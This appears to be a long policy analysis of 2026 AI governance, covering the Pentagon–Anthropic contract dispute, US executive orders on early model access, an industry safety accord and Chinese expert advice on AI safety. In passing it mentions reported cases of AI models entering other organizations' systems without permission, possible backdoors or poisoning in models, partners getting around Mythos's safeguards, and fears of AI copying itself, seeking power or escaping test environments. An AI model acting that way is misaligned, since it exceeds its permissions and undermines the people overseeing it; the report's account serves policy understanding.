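The department argues that voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces within the law, whereas nobody elected Amodei. In Hegseth's view, a vendor that forbids lawful uses is therefore trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders also said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The department's practical worry is that a commander under attack can't rely on reaching someone by phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, put the argument more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty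 created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. The company didn't think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous killing, given the consequences of a mistake. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible. If the department disagreed, it could buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

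The two sides were closer than their public insults suggested, since both accepted that the department could choose another supplier. They disagreed mainly about gaps in the law. An "all lawful uses" term protects Americans only as well as current law does, and Anthropic thought the law on surveillance was out of date. Its concern was reasonable, but a private contract is a poor way to fix an outdated law, because the protection disappears when the government changes supplier. Congress could instead set limits that apply to every vendor and to the government's own models.

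### Limits on use and the safety of the model

The dispute mixed the question of how people may use a model with the question of whether the model is safe. Limits on use apply even to a model that works perfectly, while a model's safety depends on whether it behaves as its developers intend, whoever is using it.

Anthropic's limits on the department were purely contractual. The company couldn't see the department's prompts or enforce the terms by technical means. But Michael justified the designation mainly by questioning the model's safety. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't dispute, that it can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The model doesn't change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has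 to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Nobody can rule this out, because outsiders can't fully inspect how any large model works. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so a real concern about tampering would call for better tests of every supplier's models.

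Anthropic's objections also mixed technical and political arguments. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, which tests can measure and a better model might achieve. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly political, since a more accurate model would only make surveillance more effective. Outside advisers have reason to keep the two kinds of argument separate, because officials who defer to engineers about how often a model fails may not defer to them about privacy.

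Katsas's ruling makes the two questions harder to separate. Developers can use training both to make a model refuse harmful requests and to keep it from pursuing its own aims. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, a safety measure could get a supplier banned. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court in October that this would discourage companies from adopting safeguards. No company is known to have dropped a safeguard because of the ruling.

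Companies may also become less willing to discuss the dangers of AI in public. In November the America First Policy Institute supported the department in court by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats from advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company deciding whether to publish an alarming test result now has to consider how the government's lawyers might use it.

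### OpenAI's terms, the May agreements and the June directive

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In July it said in published principles that its contracts do not allow the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, OpenAI had obtained both of the limits for which the government had punished Anthropic, and a third.

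People disagree about what those limits are worth. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater". Phillip Torrone, who runs the electronics company Adafruit, thought OpenAI had the same red lines in different words, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. The wording could matter a great deal, though. Michael had complained that Anthropic's terms would bind the department "beyond what is in the law". If OpenAI's terms only restate the law, the department gave up very little. OpenAI also presented itself differently, saying that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

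In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on Trump's June directive on AI in national security mentions these agreements but doesn't give their terms. With eight suppliers, a refusal by any one of them would affect the department less.

Trump made that approach policy in the June directive, a National Security Presidential Memorandum. He told the national security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. They must ensure that the systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", and that no company or other body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on. He ordered Hegseth to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, and he replaced a Biden-era memorandum that he blamed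 for dependence on single vendors. The agencies may not conduct "unlawful surveillance" of Americans, so existing law remains the limit, as the department wanted.

The important words for model safety are "steerable" and "controllable", because they describe much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. But the White House's summary includes no test for either quality and no indication of who would judge a failure. The approval rule would stop a vendor from switching off a system in the middle of a battle, but it could also delay an urgent repair if the vendor discovered that its model was deceiving its users.

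Trump also created an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. Safety researchers could come to advise the agencies through it, depending on whom officials choose and what they allow those people to see.

### Whether a state could take over an unwilling company

A government that can't get the terms it wants might try to take control of the company. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, argued that a takeover could destroy what the government wanted to acquire. He assumed that a determined government can always find or create the legal power. He saw the obstacle as tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people have but can't write down.

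On his account, a government can seize computers, data and a finished model, but there is no reliable method for building the next one. Researchers choose settings partly by instinct and often can't explain why a training run succeeded. A few of them make the difference between a leading company and an average one. Many are already rich, care about their employer's mission, and can move freely to a rival because California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements. Meta paid enormous sums to hire star researchers from competitors and still hadn't caught up when he wrote in 2026.

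He then imagined how the conflict with Anthropic might escalate. The government forces the company to hand over an existing model, which competitors surpass within months. It then demands a newer model, which refuses some military tasks because of its training. After a legal fight, the government compels Anthropic to retrain the model. Staff do the work without enthusiasm, and it takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave, probably starting with alignment researchers, whose work the order most directly affects. Investors become alarmed, the government props up the company in return for board seats, and security rules slow everyone down. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

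For safety, who leaves first matters as much as the decline. A state that coerced a company might lose the people most able to warn it that a system was dangerous and keep those who objected least.

Events have tested only a little of this thought experiment. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain anything, and investors weren't scared off. Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen sharply by the time of the September ruling, although Lin's injunction had protected much of its business since March. A government could also try to avoid this sequence by working with a more willing competitor, as the department did.

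jhallard himself gave the best reply, which is that AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one in which 15 executives supervise automated work would resemble an ordinary defence contractor. Governments know how to pressure executives by replacing them, regulating them or making them personally liable, so the state might only have to wait for research to be automated. This reply has grown stronger during 2026, as researchers at companies such as OpenAI have handed more of their work to AI agents. It isn't conclusive, because machines might be unable to replace the judgment of the last few dozen people. But staff who want to negotiate safety rules for a national project will probably get better terms if they do so early.

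### The leverage of suppliers and employees

The department lost a model it valued because of Anthropic's refusal, but it didn't change its policy. "Any lawful use" remained its standard term, and other companies took over the work. The refusal did slow the department down, since it had to keep using Claude for months after calling Anthropic a threat.

Anthropic had more leverage when it offered something its rivals lacked. In April, weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again, White House officials were discussing how to work with it on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. News reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a newer version available on Amazon's cloud service for the US government on 1 December. Public-sector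 security teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme, so the company is again setting conditions for government users. OpenAI's results on the British network test suggest that such an advantage may be brief.

Anthropic also had enough commercial income to refuse the Pentagon's demands and go to court, despite the expected losses. It estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. A smaller company that depended on Pentagon contracts might have had to give in before a court could intervene.

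Employees had less direct influence. After the ultimatum, 856 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. OpenAI made its deal anyway. Its contract limits cover both subjects, but no public evidence shows that the letter led to them. Executives can easily ignore a letter unless they believe the signatories might leave. Employees also supported Anthropic in both courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited a brief by 38 people working in AI as evidence that the government's actions discouraged professional debate about catastrophic misuse.

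In a national AI project, a supplier would lose most of its control once the state had the model's weights. Anthropic couldn't even see how the department was using Claude. A company that wanted a say over safety would need to get its conditions into the agreement before handing over the model. Its researchers would keep some leverage for longer, because the state would still need them to build the next model.

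## Outside influence on US federal AI policy in 2026

Anthropic tried to set conditions through its own contract with one department. Other outsiders tried in 2026 to influence federal orders and agreements covering the whole American AI industry. Drafts of some leaked, and people involved in others talked to reporters, so it's sometimes possible to see who changed what.

### The Genesis Mission and the safety of its AI

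The nearest thing to a US national AI project is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI for science. Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The department is building a platform that connects its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data, AI models for particular sciences, and robotic laboratories that AI can direct. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade.

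When a government laboratory trains a model on its own supercomputer, officials can stop the training run and keep the model. Parts of Genesis may therefore meet both of IAPS's conditions for a state-led project, though the models involved are much narrower than AGI.

Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, declined early in 2026 to say what it would cost, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Partners had committed more than $800 million by July, according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). In October the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, and the first year's total reached 297, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). For example, the University of Washington is building tools to design enzymes, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory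 is developing a platform to run particle accelerators autonomously.

The security provisions in Trump's order require the Department of Energy to vet users, protect classified data, follow export controls and set strict cybersecurity standards for outside partners. The order has no provision on whether the AI itself behaves as its developers intend. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on six subjects, including the platform's capabilities, users and scientific results, but not the safety of its models. The words "aligned" and "alignment" appear several times, but only in reference to matching programmes to national goals.

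Gil told FedScoop that every part of the mission has "a red-team, blue-team element". His teams use powerful AI both to attack and to defend the mission's own systems. This testing can show whether an intruder could get in, but it isn't designed to show whether an AI agent running an accelerator would take a dangerous shortcut to finish an experiment. The omission matters more for agents that plan experiments and control equipment than for a narrow model that predicts the shape of a molecule. The laboratories also have their own rules for hazardous equipment, so someone may be considering the problem despite the gap in the order.

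Outsiders can take part in the mission in several ways. The department named 24 companies as collaborators in December 2025, and later invited universities and philanthropies to an event for potential partners. It also published an open request for information, and Gil said the replies would help the department form its research teams. It has since set up a consortium of partners. Under the order, the White House is to coordinate fellowships that place researchers in the national laboratories, though the fellows are supposed to work on applying AI to science.

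None of this obliges officials to act on safety advice, and an invitation to comment isn't evidence that a comment changed anything. The best opportunity may be the mission's list of scientific challenges, which had 26 entries in early 2026. The energy secretary must update the list every year in consultation with the White House and other agencies. Outside researchers could help an agency propose a challenge on making AI agents reliable in laboratories. If the department accepted it, the mission would have a reason to pay for safety research and wouldn't have to slow its other projects.

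### How 90 days of early access became 30

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. Taking part is voluntary, and officials may not use this part of the order to create a licensing system.

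Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day period on 21 May, in front of the heads of the leading companies. Officials had spent weeks negotiating the wording and had briefed the companies, and at least Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, according to Fortune (2026). Other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reported. Between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks each called the president to object. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March. He had seen the draft and indicated that he could accept it, so his call surprised the officials who had written it.

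Sacks argued that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice, slow American companies down and help China. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already on their way. The callers also had allies inside the government. Semafor reported that they appealed to officials at the National Economic Council and to staff in the vice president's office. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among those who wanted Trump to sign.

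Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), citing a source quoted by Axios, credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the council's deputy director, with the final order's shorter access period, voluntary design and ban on licensing. However, the leaked draft was already voluntary and contained the same sentence ruling out licences as the signed order. Sacks and Baasch may have won those two points earlier in the drafting, but the phone calls didn't produce them. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to the draft that leaked on 22 May. The calls therefore appear to have delayed the order by 12 days and shortened the maximum access period by two-thirds.

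Sacks has confirmed some involvement. He called the change to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. He also said he had taken part in discussions where everyone agreed the order would apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

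A practical argument for the shorter period is that fewer models would be under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if the government reviewed every model and used the whole period each time, it would have about six under review at once with a 90-day limit and about two with a 30-day limit. CAISI, with its $10 million budget, would struggle to review six models simultaneously.

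Thirty days is probably enough to run tests that already exist. The British institute spent five months building its hardest network test, but a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took less than a day. A month is much less likely to be enough if a new model can do something nobody has a test for, or if banks and hospitals need time to repair the weaknesses it finds.

Some outside critics wanted the order to go further, while others worried that it went too far. Days before the cancelled ceremony, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies asked the president to make testing mandatory. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the signed order a step in the right direction but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive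 order*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute feared that the National Security Agency's broad discretion could let officials punish companies they were fighting with, such as Anthropic, according to WHDH's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. His worry is reasonable after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a secret test would make such abuse harder to prove.

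### The confidential framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the details with AI developers. Officials finished by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. These companies may therefore have had less influence on the final wording than the order suggests. Companies that officials hadn't briefed would have to decide whether to join the scheme without being able to read it.

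Twenty-eight organizations wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They pointed out that early access could give the government power to restrict what the public may use, and that the public couldn't hold officials to account for rules it hadn't seen. They thought sharing the text only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and might let the large companies shape the rules in their own favour. They also wrote that Congress needed the framework because it was considering its own laws on advanced AI.

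The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts of the framework. This is a sensible compromise, because a developer that knew the exact questions in a hacking test could train a model to look weaker than it is. But publishing who may apply, how long a review takes and what happens after a worrying result wouldn't spoil the test. The White House still hadn't released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that month. The groups were asking to read a finished document, so they had already missed the chance to influence its first version.

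### How the companies came to draft the Accord

Over the summer, officials also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that would set rules for the makers of the most advanced models. That order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Trump and six companies instead signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.)

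The idea for the pledge came from Zuckerberg, according to a source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg had sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping the week before, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then suggested to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that the main companies agree on principles before their next meeting with Trump. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped persuade them, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive came to the meeting but didn't sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times).

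Each company that trains and deploys advanced models is supposed to have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
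3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking followed a series of accidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

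The third layer is weaker than it may sound. The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This doesn't establish that a model is safe, because a company with modest controls could pass if they worked as designed. The signatories also set no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but they promised to meet regularly to develop standards.

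The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Officials met the companies on 3 December and set target dates, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will put its controls into practice. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to check against. Anyone can check whether a company has made its announcement by 31 December, which was harder to do with the commitments in the September text.

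### Who had the most influence

The public evidence of outside influence is strongest for a few technology leaders who could reach the president. Several news organizations reported the phone calls in May, and Sacks has described some of his part in the later discussions. The evidence for Zuckerberg's role in the Accord is weaker because it comes mainly from one unnamed source, but the account is detailed and fits his public support for the result.

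The AI industry was divided over the May order. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured it but couldn't save it, although officials had briefed them and they build some of the most capable models. They had gone through the formal process, while Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg called Trump after that process had ended. Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that Trump's AI policy depends on whoever spoke to him last. That may be an exaggeration, because Trump signed a very similar order less than two weeks later. Even so, persuading officials may not be enough to protect a safety rule if an opponent can still call the president.

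Anthropic influenced the June order through its model Mythos. In March its leaders told the White House that Mythos was an "unstoppable weapon", according to people quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). After the company announced the model in April, Bessent and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting of bank chiefs about it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes Mythos as a major driver of the government's discussions. Anthropic therefore helped put hacking by AI on the president's agenda while it was suing his administration. But it couldn't control his response, and the order covers only the hacking danger that Mythos had made obvious.

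Advocacy groups can't claim a similar success. Bannon's group asked for mandatory testing, but the order remained voluntary. The 28 organizations asked for a document that was still secret when CBS News checked. Pressure from advocacy groups may have mattered indirectly, because growing demands for regulation gave the companies a reason to offer something milder. That inference is based on timing, since Zuckerberg and Johnson were discussing regulation when the idea for the Accord arose. No participant has been quoted as saying that a campaign changed any of the text.

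Independent experts are the hardest group to assess. Frazier and Dean Ball, another former White House AI adviser, had proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier notes that the May draft was similar. The drafters may not have used the proposal, though, since the Biden administration had already made developers share test results. A clearer case came in June, when Anthropic's partners found ways around Mythos's safeguards and the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the model. These partners had early access and a specific technical fault to report, like the engineers who found faults in nuclear warheads.

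Some outside influence may not show up in public records. The Wilson Center checked the 103 recommendations in the administration's July 2025 AI plan and couldn't verify any progress on 33 of them from public sources. It found that CAISI had published several evaluations of Chinese models, but it found no public record of how agencies used the results. Outside researchers may also have helped design the classified hacking test without being able to say so.

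Advocates will soon have another chance to influence federal AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force is supposed to work with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure operators and AI companies. Independent AI researchers are not on that list, so they may need to go through one of the groups that are.

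### Self-policing, or the beginning of a standard

Trump praised the Accord as "tremendous self-policing", but critics can object to it for the same reason. Each company writes its own controls, hires its own auditor and reports to its own directors. If an auditor is too strict, the company can look for another. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves". Emma Hatheway had similarly criticized the May draft in Tech Policy Press, arguing that a review designed with the companies under review isn't meaningful oversight.

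The more hopeful view is that the Accord gives later lawmakers a basis for legislation. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it a start, although Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. If the companies meet their deadlines, they will have standards in writing, working auditors and board committees by February. Congress could then make these practices mandatory, and the companies would find it hard to argue that compliance was impossible.

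There is some precedent for a policy surviving in this way. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, but Senator Mark Warner described Trump's June order as a rehash of proposals from Biden's. Trump's version was weaker, because Biden had required companies to share their safety results and Trump only invited them to share their models.

A law based on the Accord could even leave the public with less protection than it has now, if Congress copied the four layers and cancelled stronger state rules. California already requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety information, and New York will from January. In March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some state AI laws. Advocates who want to turn the Accord into law therefore need to consider the state rules it would replace as carefully as its own requirements.

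For now, the Accord is better described as self-policing, because no outsider can enforce it and the promised standards don't exist yet. Its value as a template for law depends on how specific those standards are. Lawmakers could directly adopt a rule that a company must report every case of a model leaving its test environment, but they would first have to define what a promise of "robust" monitoring requires.

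A state AI project could borrow the four layers too, but it would have to fill some large gaps. The Accord doesn't require anyone to get permission to begin or continue a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse's design would let auditors and junior researchers stop a run, but the Accord doesn't. A government laboratory might have no board of directors, so Congress or the president would have to create an independent body to receive the reports.

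The Accord still includes a commitment to monitor alignment while a model is in training, which the orders on Genesis and early access lack. Trump signed the Accord alongside the companies. If his administration began its own project, advisers could ask it to do at least what it had asked of Google and OpenAI, and officials would find that request harder to dismiss than one in an advocacy group's letter.

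## How Chinese experts advise Beijing on AI safety

Chinese experts have regular ways of reaching the leadership, and several of those who worry most about AI already hold posts in state institutions. Their influence on a particular decision is hard to trace. Reporters could establish who telephoned Trump before he called off a signing ceremony in May, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can establish who spoke to Xi Jinping before he made a decision, because drafts seldom leak and officials seldom describe their arguments to journalists. To judge the experts' influence, outsiders have to compare what they publish with what the Communist Party and the ministries later adopt.

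### Whether Beijing is already pursuing AGI

A Chinese national AI project would build on what the state is already doing, and analysts disagree about what that is. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues that AGI is already a top priority of central planning.

Johnson's evidence begins with a 2017 plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, which included research on "general" AI models and theory. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's ruling committee, that China needed disruptive breakthroughs in AI. From 2020, Beijing and other local governments set up AGI institutes, competitions and subsidies. In April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".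 That August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson thinks asking whether Beijing prefers AGI or practical applications is a mistake. He says planners expect applications to bring growth and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs to free China from foreign technology.

Early in 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a debate on the same question between an imaginary believer and sceptic, and judged that the sceptic won. It found no central push for AGI and no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke agreed later that year in The Wire China, writing that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that the top leaders had not made it a national target.

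Part of the dispute is about translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean AGI or "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks without matching people at nearly all of them. The Politburo first used the term in spring 2023, and a couple of months later an article in the Party newspaper People's Daily explained it in the weaker sense. Johnson's local examples may also refer to general-purpose AI, since Beijing's city government put the term in a plan that also covered medicine, finance and self-driving cars. He also reads AGI ambitions into Xi's 2018 speech, although he accepts that Xi didn't use the term.

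Beijing's spending is better evidence of its aims than its vocabulary, and in 2025 the spending supported the sceptics. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, but the projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years, but that was for the whole AI industry, including robotics and new materials. ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that China had probably added more than a million AI chips in 2024 and scattered them among small, underused data centres. American export controls limited the supply of the best chips, but a government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have concentrated the ones it had.

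Johnson's documents don't show the state deciding when a training run starts or taking the finished model, so the sceptics have the better case that no national project existed. Johnson is more convincing that one could start quickly, because the institutes, computing centres and planning targets already exist.

Since then, Chinese companies have become more ambitious. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Its co-founder Tang Jie and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have recently discussed AGI in public, according to a commentary published by Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute.

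The government has also moved to tighten its control. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed export rules that would require companies to get a licence before sending their best models abroad, as Colville explained in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. A model would need a licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ operations in training or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The ministries would ban the export of models that are very good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying themselves. Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, so licences could give officials a say in each major release, or just add paperwork. Either way, the rules are closer to soft nationalization than to a national project. An American national project might push Beijing further, but no public evidence from 2026 shows Beijing merging Chinese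 companies' work.

### The state's own laboratories

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is the laboratory with the most explicit AGI mission. The city government and two national ministries backed its founding in 2020, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer-vision expert who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's task is basic research on "general intelligent agents" with the core mental abilities of a person.

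The Shanghai AI Laboratory matters more for safety. It builds the InternLM models, but it also has a dedicated safety programme and produces about one in ten of the Chinese papers in a database of frontier safety research, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. In 2026 it released a safety platform called Shu'an. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another state-backed body, also builds models and does some safety work.

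None of these laboratories leads Chinese AI. Colville reported in *AI Safety & Xi Jinping Thought* that the highest-scoring Chinese open-weight model in September 2026 came from Xiaomi, which mostly makes phones and cars and has a model team of about 100 people. A national project would therefore need the companies' engineers, as an American one would. It would have less trouble finding people who work on safety, because the Chinese state already employs some. But their institutions are also trying to build better models, and safety work competes with that goal for money and computing power.

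### How advice reaches the leadership

The most prestigious channel is the Politburo study session, where an expert explains a subject to the country's leaders and suggests policy. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who heads the Pengcheng Laboratory, lectured at the 2018 session on AI, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University at the one in April 2025. Officials choose the subject and the speaker, and a scientist invited to speak won't necessarily ask for caution. Gao, for example, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition" in People's Daily in February 2025.

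Scientists can also write directly to the leadership. In the best-known example, four senior scientists urged Deng Xiaoping in March 1986 to keep China from falling behind in advanced technology. Deng approved the idea within two days, and it became the 863 Programme, which funded Chinese research for decades. More routinely, universities, think tanks and news agencies send leaders confidential reports. A leader may write an instruction on a report, which ministries then have to follow. The reports are not public, and the instructions usually aren't either, so outsiders can't count how many reports have dealt with AI safety.

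Ministries have their own think tanks. The most important for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry. It works on national standards, tests models and organizes companies' safety commitments, and in November 2025 it published a 58-page report on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

Legal scholars go further and draft entire laws. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law in 2023, and a group from several universities published another draft in 2024. The State Council had begun work on an AI law by then, but the legislature instead added a passage on AI to the existing Cybersecurity Law. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes that passage as mainly a policy signal, with no new binding duties for developers. The scholars' drafts may still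 prove useful, because in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

Experts also try to persuade officials in public. Officials take concepts and wording from a debate among intellectuals that Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the "world of ideas", a phrase from Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government, wrote in Study Times, a newspaper the Central Party School publishes to educate officials. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Zeng warned of an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl and wrote that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable.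 He also wanted people to stay involved whenever AI systems improve themselves.

### From scientists' warnings to the Five-Year Plan

Official Chinese documents now mention the danger that people might lose control of AI, and scientists were the first to raise it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. In 2023 prominent Chinese figures attended Britain's AI summit, and some signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

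In May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Science* that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*). Their co-authors included Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and two other Tsinghua professors, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan. Xue leads Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, so the warning carried the names of people Chinese officials knew well.

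Two months later, the Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on reform at its Third Plenum. One of the resolution's goals, in Concordia AI's translation, was "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Such meetings set the government's overall direction, and a speaker in FAR.AI's talk *AI Policy in China* called the passage one of the strongest public signs that top leaders were concerned. The Science article can't have started this, since the drafters had been at work for months. The public record doesn't show whether the article's Chinese authors had made the same case earlier in private, or whether officials were reacting to ChatGPT and the foreign summits.

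In September 2024 a committee guided by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published an AI safety framework. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself and seeking power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In early 2025 the government listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks in its national emergency plan, according to an article copied on Longterm Wiki.

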